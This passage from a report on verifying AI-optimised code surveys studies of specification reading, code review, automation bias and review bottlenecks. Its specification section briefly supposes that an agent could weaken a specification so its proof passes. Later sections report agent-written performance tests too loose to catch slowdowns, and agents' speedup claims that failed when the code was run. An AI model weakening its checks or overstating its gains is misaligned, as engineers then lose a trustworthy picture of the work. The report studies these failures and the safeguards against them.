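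Random guessing among three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Some participants may have noticed that a specification was faulty but picked the wrong reason, which counted as an error.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. In practice, this tendency leads people to accept faulty specifications. A proof does not protect against this, because the checker will confirm that the program meets the faulty specification. Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

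Self-rated familiarity with formal methods correlated only modestly with score (0.28). People who were familiar with formal methods tended to be overconfident.

Siu and colleagues also summarise three earlier lines of research, all on people with some training:

| Researchers | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vinter and colleagues | Computer scientists trained in the specification language Z | They often used everyday reasoning instead of logic, especially when a specification mentioned familiar things. Years of experience predicted accuracy best. |
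| Bollin and colleagues | Students in a course on specification | They interpreted 89% of symbols correctly, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations. |
| Greenman and colleagues | Students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic | They made many mistakes when turning English into logic, but did well when turning logic into English. |

Greenman's result is the most encouraging for Hickey's argument, since a reviewer only has to read specifications, not write them. However, the capture-the-flag task required participants to work out everything a formula permits, which is harder than translating it correctly. Bollin's students also did worse as the questions moved from recognising symbols to drawing conclusions.

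The 45% figure does not measure the accuracy of professional reviewers. Most of Siu's participants were beginners, whereas an engineer who has worked on a router for years knows what it is supposed to do. Engineers can also discuss a specification and run examples. But the game's specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, far fewer than a 25-line specification with its definitions. The experiments don't support the assumption that a short, precise specification is easy to judge.

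### Making the judgement easier

Rewriting specifications in a friendlier form did not help people much. Siu and colleagues showed some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. This makes sense if the difficulty is working out what a rule permits, since translating the rule into English doesn't change what it permits.

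Hickey proposes automatic checks that bring out those consequences before a person reads the specification. For example, besides the access rule, the router's specification requires that messages survive encoding and decoding, and it limits the rate of messages and the work spent on each. These requirements seem reasonable, but none of them requires the router to forward a permitted message, so a router that refused every message would satisfy the specification.

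A witness check catches this extreme case by requiring a proof that the router forwards at least one message for at least one user, although a router that forwarded a single message and refused all others would still pass. The same check is useful for an optimisation that is correct only under a condition P. If P requires a list to have more than 100 elements and also fewer than 64, no list qualifies, so "for every x, if P(x) then f(x) = g(x)" is true for any g. Requiring an example of an x that satisfies P exposes the mistake.

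Example inputs can expose that remaining gap. In Hickey's design, a separate agent reads the original English request and writes concrete cases with expected results, such as a permitted user whose message should go through. The specification must imply each result. The router's specification does not imply that this message goes through, so the check fails and the engineer learns that a requirement is missing. The method catches a missing requirement only if the agent writes a case that depends on it.

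Hickey also plants faults in the code, as mutation testing does, and expects the proof to fail for each. If a planted fault makes the router drop permitted messages and the proof still succeeds, the specification has a gap. A failed proof is weaker evidence that the specification forbids the fault, because a proof can also fail when its steps no longer fit the altered code, even if that code still meets the specification. To be sure, someone has to show that the faulty code violates the specification, ideally with a counterexample that a person can read.

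An agent that controls the specification could also weaken it to make a proof easier, so Hickey locks the specification while the agent writes code. Some of these checks already run daily on a public Lean project. Hickey reports no figures for how many faulty specifications the checks catch or how much they improve people's judgement.

Hickey has also designed a reading experiment in which software engineers and language models answer questions about five specifications, each written in two formal notations and in ordinary mathematics. To catch readers who answer from memory, one question in each set cannot be answered from the specification, and one specification contains a deliberately wrong clause. The experiment had not begun when Hickey described it. It compares notations, so it will not measure the effect of witnesses, examples or planted faults.

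## What people find and miss when they read code

If engineers read only the specification, as Hickey proposes, they give up whatever they would have found in the code. Researchers have measured how many faults people find by reading code since the 1970s, mostly by giving them programs with known faults and counting the ones they report. Nearly all of these programs were written by hand, and for clarity more than speed, so the studies tested an easier task than reading an optimiser's output.

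### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers check three short Fortran programs with 28 faults between them. The programmers worked for NASA and one of its contractors and had ten years' experience on average. Each used a different method on each program:

- Code reading: the programmer worked out what each small piece of the source code did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification. Readers never ran the program.
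- Functional testing: the programmer wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code.
- Structural testing: the programmer wrote tests until every statement had run, and only then received the specification to judge the outputs.

Code readers detected 16.0 percentage points more of a program's faults than testers did (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 22.1), and they found faults faster. They did so even though the source code had no comments and most of them used functional testing at work. In two earlier rounds with 42 students, reading was no better than functional testing.

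In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, Juristo, Vegas and colleagues repeated the comparison with students and got the opposite result. Six of their replications, with a total of 348 students, included code reading. The three C programs were 146 to 209 lines long and contained seven faults each. On average, 47% of readers reported a given fault, while 79% of functional testers and 78% of structural testers wrote a test that exposed it.

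Experience probably explains part of the difference, but the researchers also counted differently. Basili and Selby credited testers with a fault only if they noticed the wrong output. Juristo and colleagues credited anyone whose test triggered the fault, and at one site the students never ran their tests. The second count is more relevant to optimised software, because differential testing doesn't overlook a wrong output. It can also run far more tests than these students wrote by hand. A reader is therefore unlikely to find more of the faults that ordinary inputs trigger than differential testing does. Differential testing is weak at finding faults that appear on one input in a billion, but neither experiment was designed around such faults.

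The kind of fault mattered too. Basili and Selby's readers found more interface faults than the testers did. In an interface fault, one part of a program wrongly relies on something about another, for example that it has already filled an array with blanks. The missing-key fault in the weather-station program is similar, since the candidate relies on the map already holding the station. A test exposes such a fault only if its input breaks the assumption, but a reader can notice the assumption in the code. Functional testers did better on control faults, which send the program down the wrong branch.

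These percentages may not hold for other programs or readers. In Juristo's replications, reading came close to testing on one of the three programs and did much worse on the other two, and the researchers could find nothing in the programs to explain the difference. Students also missed different faults from one another, and at least one student found each fault. In the earlier experiment, readers estimated how many faults they had found more accurately than testers did, which is an advantage in anyone whose approval counts.

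### Security faults are easy to read past

Security reviewers look for faults that normal use never reveals. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the variation between them may therefore come from how readily they report a suspected vulnerability, as also seems true of the two reviewers in *CISB-Bench*.

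In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review code with one well-known fault. The code used outside input without checking that it was safe. Many reviewers who missed the fault at first found it once the researchers warned them that the code had a vulnerability, so they knew enough to recognise it but had not been looking for it. Sixty reviewers (41%) missed it even after the warning.

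This suggests that people reviewing an optimised program may find more if they are asked a specific question than if they are simply asked to approve it. "Does the candidate still erase the password?" directs them to something they could easily miss when checking for speed and correct results. Such a question only helps if somebody knows to ask it and the source code contains the answer. A reader of C source can't see that the compiler will later remove the code that erases the password.

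### What ordinary reviews produce

Outside experiments, only a minority of the issues found in code review involve wrong behaviour. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified the issues from nine industrial reviews and 23 student reviews. About 75% had no effect on the program's visible behaviour but affected how easily the next programmer could understand and change the code, such as a misleading name, a missing comment or a function that should have been two. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, examined more than 1,400 changes that reviewers had prompted in two open-source projects and found the same ratio of three to one.

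Both studies looked at code written by people and counted the issues reviewers raised, not the share of faults they caught. Authors usually test a change before submitting it, so fewer wrong results than awkward names remain for reviewers to find. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that readers are poor at finding functional faults, but it does show that a team would lose most of the issues its reviews now find if it replaced review with equivalence checking. Equivalence checks don't detect problems such as badly named variables.

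Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that besides raising issues, people use review comments to ask how code works, discuss its tests and share what they know about the project. They also went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This could mean that the AI-generated code had more wrong with it or was harder to follow.

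### Why optimised code is harder to read

Programmers arrange code partly to help readers, and an optimiser may remove that arrangement. For example, a program might calculate a day's average temperature in one function and its highest temperature in another. Merging the two saves a pass through the data but loses the function names that showed what each piece was for. Someone reading the merged loop has to work that out again, then check that neither calculation interferes with the other.

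Optimised code may also depend on a fact that is true somewhere else in the program. The following Python function checks whether a name is in a list:

```python
# original program
def known(name, names):
    for n in names:
        if n == name:
            return True
    return False

# candidate
def known(name, names):
    i = bisect_left(names, name)
    return i < len(names) and names[i] == name
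```

The candidate uses binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list where the name could be. For a list of a million names, it needs about 20 comparisons instead of up to a million. It works only if the list is in alphabetical order. When searching for Oslo in the list Oslo, Bern, Rome, it first compares Oslo with Bern. Oslo comes later in the alphabet, so it then checks only the names after Bern and wrongly reports that Oslo is missing.

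These lines don't show whether the list is sorted. The function that loads the names may sort them, or whoever maintains the file may habitually keep it in order. If the function doesn't sort them, tests still pass as long as the test file happens to be in order, and the fault appears months later when somebody adds a name at the end. A reader has an advantage over tests here only if they know where the names come from.

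Low-level code causes a different difficulty. Processors divide slowly, so compilers replace division by a constant with a multiplication and a shift. For a 32-bit unsigned number x:

```c
q = x / 3;                                // original program
q = ((uint64_t)x * 2863311531u) >> 33;    // candidate
```

The constant is (2³³ + 1)/3, and shifting right by 33 places divides by 2³³ and drops the fraction. Before the fraction is dropped, the result is x/3 plus an excess of less than 1/6. The fractional part of x/3 is at most 2/3, so adding the excess never reaches the next whole number, and q is always right.

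If the constant ended in 0 instead of 1, the candidate would be wrong for every positive multiple of 3, returning 0 for x = 3, for example. Hardly anyone could see this by looking at the ten digits, and a solver can do the algebra faster than a reader. A test with x = 3 exposes the wrong constant, and a solver can prove the right one correct for all 32-bit numbers. Low-level arithmetic is therefore where people least need to read the code, even though it is the most intimidating kind of optimised code. Readers are more useful for checking the binary search, which looks simple but depends on where the list came from.

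Two experiments on ordinary code support the idea that difficulty makes readers less reliable. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision that was sometimes incorrect. Developers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. Confusion could instead have made them reject more revisions, which would have been less harmful. In *Working Memory, Code Ordering and Code Review Performance*, an experiment with 50 software developers, reviewers were more effective on smaller changes. Their working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind at once, was associated with finding some kinds of defect but not others.

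Engineers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by choosing what the optimiser searches for. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system of that name, in which language models propose programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The system produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, using a few lines of arithmetic on the processor time and memory that a job needs and a machine has free. The rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google said it preferred the rule to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the rule is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The rule also performed better, so this case doesn't show how much performance Google would have given up for a rule its engineers could read.

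### More code than people can read carefully

Participants in an experiment get one short program and enough time to read it, while reviewers at work face a queue that AI agents have made longer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured this with records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks engineering work for its customers. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI tools with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools.

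In the August 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's study, which covers 718 firms, adopting AI agents raised the number of lines of code written by 30% and the number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review) by 23%. Finished work, measured by tasks firms marked as complete, did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to reviews, which took longer, drew more comments, and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

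Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives figures from their November revision, which follows 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7%, of borderline significance |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
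| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

The typical firm in the data has responded to the extra code by spending longer reading it and moving people from writing code to reviewing it. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams approve the extra code without much reading, but withdrew the claim on seeing these results. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, so a firm can't quickly increase its review capacity by hiring.

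The flat bug count is encouraging, but it doesn't show that readers still catch the same share of faults. Most of these firms (79.1%) had also adopted AI review tools, which may have caught some. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than others, and that counts of bug reports are a poor substitute for records of outages. Using other data, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also find in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that large gains in code written shrink by the time of release. They attribute this bottleneck to work that people still have to do.

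*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 325 of whom finished it. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and stands to gain from a shortage of human reviewers. Among respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said that pull requests had grown. Although 82% said that developers read most or all AI-generated code before merging it, 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

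Developers who check AI code for their own use seem to read even less. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people and found that only 25.0% thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing when there was any. These results are compatible with Chen and Stratton's, because a firm with paying customers and appointed reviewers can insist that people read the code, while a volunteer project often can't.

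### Automation bias and plausible code

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated result and do less checking of one's own. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person accepts a wrong suggestion, such as an optimiser's faulty rewrite. In an error of omission, a person misses something, such as an input that no test covers, because the tool did not point it out.

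Spinellis argues more broadly that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change won't work, but someone who reviews an AI-generated change that has already passed its tests can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. People are poor judges of their own understanding, especially of how mechanisms work. Human errors have many causes, including slips, overload and misremembered rules, and another person, thinking differently, can often spot them. A language model, however, produces likely-looking text, so even its faulty code tends to look right.

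The author of a human-written change usually understood it, even though reviewers never had to. If an AI agent writes the change and the reviewer only thinks they understand it, possibly nobody does. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 93.1% of respondents said AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand.

Experiments give little support to the simpler idea that people check code less carefully because they know a machine wrote it. Singh and colleagues told some developers that a person had written the revision and others that an AI had, and found no statistically supported effect on their decisions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. A note saying that the author had used AI made no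 detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author.

In one experiment, engineers rated the same code higher for quality, readability and security when they believed that a principal engineer rather than a beginner had written it. This shows that irrelevant information can sway experienced reviewers' opinions, though the experiment did not measure how many bugs they found. Some reviewers also left no comment on code that contained bugs, and partway through the experiment the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

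*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two smaller experiments with different results. In one, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the changes were labelled as the work of a machine, in this case a repair tool that predated language models. In the other, 28 students repaired code from a language model, and those who knew its origin checked more in some ways and did better. The paper's own survey of 239 practitioners suggests that reviewers intend to be stricter with AI-written code. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, and 19.4% said they would block a human-written one. The survey could not measure whether reviewers would find the faults.

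The experiments with labels changed only what people believed about the code's origin, so they don't test Spinellis's claim about plausible code. A proper test would give readers unlabelled code containing comparable faults made by people and by models, and count how many of each they found. Some indirect evidence supports the claim. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions with or without AI-generated comments, then measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled them. The comments, which change how convincing code looks but not what it does, significantly affected how much of the code the programmers adopted, whatever their expertise.

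There is better evidence for errors of omission. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) studied 29 professional developers who reviewed programs either unaided or after seeing a language model's review. Those who saw the model's review agreed with most of its points and concentrated on the places it mentioned. They reported more minor issues than the unaided reviewers but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Reviewers who follow a tool's list examine the rest of the program less closely, which is a problem if the list is incomplete.

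Reviewers of optimised software usually also see automated results showing that the code passed its tests and ran faster. Seeing these results probably affects how they read the code, but these experiments did not test this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among the effects on reviewers that still need controlled studies.

Spinellis advises readers to be more vigilant. Differential testing is a better way to catch plausible-looking faults in optimised code, because its result doesn't depend on the reader's state of mind.

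### Whether a person must read every change

Many teams require a person to read every change before deployment. The case for applying this rule to optimised software depends on the claims that readers catch faults that matter, that they keep catching them as the number of changes grows, and that reading gives a team knowledge and responsibility it can't get any other way.

Readers catch some faults that matter, including ones that tests can't. A person reading the code of Jitskit's record-breaking store discovered that it was generating its data instead of storing it, even though every value it returned was correct. But readers miss too many faults to make up for weak tests. In the earlier case, the tests accepted 10 sound candidates and 20 faulty ones. If readers reject no sound candidates and catch 47% of the faulty ones, the rate for Juristo's students, about 11 faulty ones remain, so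 more than half of what the team deploys is still wrong. Even if they caught 80%, four of the 14 remaining candidates would be faulty.

The claim about volume holds only while somebody pays for the reading. According to Woodruff's account of the November figures, firms that adopted agents increased their review labour by an estimated 43.4% and cut coding labour by 22.7%. The extra review may be reasonable for new features, but it is harder to justify for small optimisations, which an agent can propose by the hundred. An hour's reading may cost more than a 1.8% saving on one program is worth. If so, requiring somebody to read every change effectively rules out small improvements.

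Pressure to hurry also weakens the rule, even if nobody repeals it. In Chen and Stratton's model, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Managers who see that difference will want faster approvals. Woodruff points out that a dashboard looks the same whether reviewers have got better at understanding changes or have stopped trying to understand them.

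Knowledge and responsibility are the best reasons to read code, but they don't apply equally to every change. People deploy compiled programs without reading the processor instructions, and they are still responsible for what the programs do. They can work this way because if something goes wrong, they correct the source code and compile it again. An AI agent's rewrite often replaces the source code itself, so the program's maintainers have to work with what the agent wrote. Someone needs to understand that code before an urgent problem arises, and an obvious time to read it is when the change is made. A team that keeps the slower original as its source and regenerates the fast version from it has much less need to read the fast version.

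Reading code also may not give reviewers the knowledge that the rule assumes. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes what a reviewer loses when a language model writes the code. With a colleague, the reviewer knows the person's strengths and which parts of the work they tend to rush, and can get an answer to a question in half a minute. A model's doubtful lines look as confident as its easy ones, so the reviewer has to read everything without knowing where to slow down. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% of respondents said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

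The person responsible for a change doesn't have to be the person who read it, either. The same survey asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. A company can make the requester answerable for an optimisation that nobody has read, as it already does with compiled code. The requester would want good evidence that the change is safe, and for a constant such as 2863311531, a proof is better than a colleague's approval. For the binary search, the requester would do better to ask the person who knows where the list comes from.

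## What people reject after the automated checks have passed

The estimate that readers would catch 47% of the faulty candidates left over from testing borrowed its rate from students who were looking for faults of every kind. Tests remove some kinds of fault far better than others, so the remaining ones may be easier or harder for a reader to find. A team deciding whether to add a check needs to know its added value, which is what it catches among the candidates that earlier checks let through. For faults, this is a conditional probability:

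P(the check rejects a candidate | the candidate is faulty and the earlier checks accepted it)

A reviewer who spots many faults may add little if the tests have already caught most of them. Suppose 100 candidates are faulty and tests reject 80 of them. A reviewer who works through ordinary examples in their head might spot 60 of the 100, but if 58 of those are among the 80 already rejected, the review catches only 2 more. A colleague who knows the rest of the program might spot only 15, but 10 of these could be among the 20 that passed the tests.

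Records from real projects usually show that someone refused a change, but not whether the change was faulty. The number of refusals is therefore an upper limit on the number of faulty changes people caught. Some teams will have lost sound optimisations because someone refused them.

### What reviewers refused at Google

ECO, the Google system whose errors included the missing-key fault, puts its changes through several automated checks before a person sees them. Lin and colleagues describe the process:

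1. Engineers search decades of Google's code history for changes that made programs faster, and build a collection of wasteful patterns and their remedies.
2. A profiler samples what programs across Google's data centres are doing. ECO uses these samples to find functions that account for between 0.1% and 25% of a program's processor time, which gives more than 10 million places to look.
3. A similarity search picks out functions that resemble a known wasteful pattern, and a language model writes an edit for each.
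4. Google's test system runs every test that the edit could affect. If one fails, the model may attempt a repair, and ECO drops the edit if that fails too.
5. The model reviews its own edit against a checklist of common mistakes.
6. The engineers who own the code accept the edit, discuss it or refuse it.
7. The profiler tracks the deployed change, and Google rolls it back, meaning that it restores the old code, if the change does harm.

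ECO has deployed more than 6,400 changes this way, saving the equivalent of several hundred thousand processor cores. Lin and colleagues give detailed outcomes for three kinds of change. The first removes unnecessary copies, where a program duplicates an object it could refer to instead. The second removes repeated map operations, such as looking up the same key twice. The third reserves memory for a vector, a list that otherwise has to move its contents to a larger block as it grows.

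| Outcome | Unnecessary copies | Map operations | Vector reservations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |
| Rejected in automated validation | 16.14% | 37.39% | 20.07% |
| Refused by reviewers | 35.81% | 46.55% | 22.87% |
| Accepted without discussion | 39.97% | 4.86% | 40.89% |
| Accepted after discussion | 6.55% | 10.49% | 15.99% |
| Deployed, then rolled back | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
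| Failed for other reasons | 1.37% | 0.56% | 0.05% |

Many changes never reached a reviewer's decision, so the refusal rate among those that did is higher than the rate in the table. For map operations, 62.04% of changes reached a decision and reviewers refused 46.55% of the original total, or 75% of those they decided on. The same calculation gives 43% for unnecessary copies and 29% for vector reservations. Map changes had the highest refusal rate even though validation had already removed a larger share of them than of any other type.

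Map changes are difficult because they restructure more code and depend on details of how C++ maps behave. The model sometimes added an entry too early or too late, or kept using the memory address of an entry after the map might have moved it. Sometimes it treated an object as a map when it was not one. Even a good map change can depend on something outside the edited lines, as in this example of a successful one, slightly simplified:

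```cpp
// original program
bool new_entry = false;
if (!count.contains(name)) {
    count[name] = 1;
    new_entry = true;
} else {
    ++count[name];
}

// candidate
int64_t value = ++count[name];
bool new_entry = (value == 1);
```

The rule that broke the weather-station program helps here, because a missing name starts at 0, the ++ raises it to 1, and the candidate correctly reports a new entry. But if another function resets a count to 0 without removing the name, the original reports an existing entry and the candidate reports a new one. Tests that never perform such a reset will still pass, but an engineer who owns the code may know immediately whether it can happen.

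Lin and colleagues do not report how many of the rejected changes were faulty. Reviewers also rejected changes because they saw no gain in speed, or because they wanted the code left alone for reasons such as style. All the results come from Gemini Pro 1.0, a model several generations old. Google has since moved ECO to newer models, so both rejection rates may be lower today. But the simple inefficiencies are running out, and Lin and colleagues find more false leads among the complex ones that remain, which could push the rates up.

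Only about 8, 2 and 5 changes were rolled back, which is good evidence that the whole process rarely causes harm that anyone notices. But a change that returns a wrong result once a month, or that leaves a password in memory, might never cause a rollback. The low rate also doesn't show how much of the safety came from the reviewers, because nobody deployed the roughly 3,360 changes they refused. Finding out would require carefully examining a random sample of those changes.

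Reviewers also made mistakes, both by rejecting correct changes and by suggesting harmful ones. ECO once added v.reserve(2), which sets aside space for two elements, and the reviewer rejected it as an error. The change would have been correct, because an assertion further down in the code required v to have exactly two elements. In another case, ECO correctly removed a redundant map lookup, but the team used the reviewer's suggestion, try_emplace, instead. Processor use rose sharply, and Google had to roll the change back. The table contains only about two rollbacks of map changes, so a reviewer's suggestion may have caused half of them.

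People were more useful in a separate exercise, in which experts scored 960 of the model's edits on whether they were correct and made the code faster. Lin and colleagues compared these scores with CodeBLEU, an automatic measure of how closely one piece of code resembles another. Here it measured how closely the model's edit resembled the one an engineer had made. The experts' scores and CodeBLEU usually agreed. But an edit that only renamed variables or changed the layout could get a high CodeBLEU score, and a real improvement that came with a lot of new documentation could get a low one. The experts scored both kinds correctly. Timing the edits would have been a better automatic check, but Lin and colleagues could not time edits to production code in isolation.

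### Whether maintainers would accept changes that pass the tests

Refusals at Google mix faults with matters of taste, and giving reviewers changes known to be acceptable is one way to estimate how much is taste. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did this with bug fixes. METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects, where maintainers are responsible for accepting changes. They reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a fix works, and 265 of these had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them which fixes were written by AI and which by people.

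The maintainers approved only 68% of the fixes that the projects had already accepted. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would refuse about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers refuse good AI fixes as often as good human ones and never accept a bad fix. The second assumption is generous to the agents. If maintainers accepted 10% of bad fixes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the fixes were good, not 50%. However, METR gave the agents one attempt each, while human contributors normally revise their work after comments.

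For each refusal, the maintainers chose a main reason: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that many refusals were for functional errors rather than style. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Maintainers accepted barely more fixes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus's failures passed the tests and fell short only on quality. If that pattern continues, human review will increasingly add value by keeping code readable. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study can't show whether the pattern continued after that.

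Tests rarely rejected a good fix. The maintainers looked at 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a valid fix for only one of those bugs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that such tests can still be too strict, because programmers write them to validate one particular change rather than every acceptable solution.

Optimised software should have fewer functional errors than these bug fixes, but its code quality should be no better. A bug fix has no correct older program to compare with, so it usually has few tests. Differential testing against the original program would probably catch many of the kinds of functional errors that METR's maintainers found by reading, but it would miss all the verbose code and ignored project standards they complained about.

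### Agents' performance changes in public projects

Peng and colleagues compared 1,130 pull requests from AI agents with 1,130 from people, all intended to improve performance and submitted to public projects by June 2026. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the people's. Both groups attempted nearly the same kinds of optimisation, and they reported some validation of the performance claim about equally often (82.3% for agents and 80.6% for people). In the smaller pilot study, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), agents reported validation much less often than people (45.7% against 63.6%).

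Much of this validation is weak. Among agents' changes that reported any, 51.4% relied mainly on an argument from the code, such as "this removes a nested loop", and 46.1% on a benchmark. Agents' use of benchmarks has since risen to the human level, about 60% in the second quarter of 2026. But for both agents and humans, only about half of the changes with validation gave a performance figure. Drawbacks are reported even less often. Of 96 changes that reported a gain from storing results or data for reuse, fewer than one in five also reported using more memory. A reviewer who relies on the description therefore often has no performance figure to judge and seldom learns of the drawbacks.

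In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 performance fixes from six agents and, unlike Peng and colleagues, ran the code for a sample of them. Before running it, they read the discussions. Projects had merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on. Nobody gave a reason in 61% of the rejections, and a reviewer asked for a measurement in only 3%.

Some merges involved hardly any review. People who ran an agent under their own account often merged its work themselves. 209 of these 306 merges came within an hour, nearly all without a written comment. In one, an agent changed an audio player to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it, and the owner merged the change four minutes later. The new code checks for stored data but never stores any, so zooming still recomputes all of it.

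The share of earlier agent changes a project had merged predicted whether it would accept a fix better than anything the researchers coded about the fix's content or tests. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent changes accepted 33% of these fixes, and projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. In the crewAI project, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some results, and the change lapsed after eight days without approval. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed the same deletion and merged it within 14 minutes.

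This seems to conflict with the experiments in which labelling code "AI" made no difference to reviewers. Part of the explanation is that those experiments required a verdict, whereas a busy maintainer can ignore a bot's request. Human contributors can also often merge their own changes without approval. In five projects that Qi and colleagues examined closely, someone else approved 35% of agents' changes and 53% of people's, but 95% of the agents' approved changes were merged, as were 96% of the people's. A low acceptance rate for agents is therefore poor evidence that their code is faulty.

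Running the fixes gave better evidence. Qi and colleagues chose rejected fixes that had been submitted with a measurement, and managed to run 23. Six achieved the claimed gain, 4 achieved part of it, and 13 failed, several because the new code was slower. They tested 30 merged fixes more thoroughly, with three sizes of input and repeated, alternating runs. Eighteen achieved the claimed gain, 3 gained less than claimed, and 9 showed no significant gain or made the code slower. These results do not show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad, because the researchers selected and measured the two groups differently. They also chose merged fixes that were easy to run in isolation, which tend to be small changes whose gains easily disappear.

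The merged fixes also had faults that neither their tests nor their reviewers had caught. Qi and colleagues generated tests for the changed lines and ran them on both versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new version behaved differently in a way that the description did not mention, and in 10 of these it failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. Two examples resemble faults that are easy to construct on paper:

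- A Java library replaced a linear search with a binary search, which can miss a key if the keys were inserted in descending order. The change was also 9% slower on the four keys in its own test, though 4.8 times as fast on 600.
- A statistics library switched to a formula for covariance that needs only one pass through the data. When the data lie far from zero, rounding errors grow until the result is 13% wrong.

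The tests that came with the fixes could seldom reveal a missing speedup. One agent added a performance test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a task that the original code finished in about 41 microseconds, so the code could become more than 2,000 times slower and still pass. A tool can detect this weakness by running the new test on the original code, which should fail if the test is a useful check of the improvement.

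Maintainers did best when they knew something about the program that the agent had missed. One agent cut a program's loading time from about 170 to 13 milliseconds by postponing some work until the first "INIT" command. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would do the postponed work anyway. Another agent submitted a 188-line change that added a cache, a store of earlier results. The maintainer closed the change because the project's query system already had a cache. In a third project, a reviewer asked what a new cache saved in practice, and the agent revised its estimate of the gain to a much smaller one. All three changes could have passed an equivalence check, and the first would also have passed a loading-time benchmark.

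### People and test generators on the same patches

Research on automatic program repair offers a more direct comparison, because people and tools judged the same changes. A repair tool alters a faulty program until its tests pass, but the resulting patch may still be wrong. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2019), Le, Bao and colleagues took 189 patches from eight repair tools. Thirty-five professional developers judged whether the patches were equivalent to fixes written by the programs' own developers. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on 118 of them. A majority judged 152 patches incorrect and 35 correct, and there was no majority on the other two.

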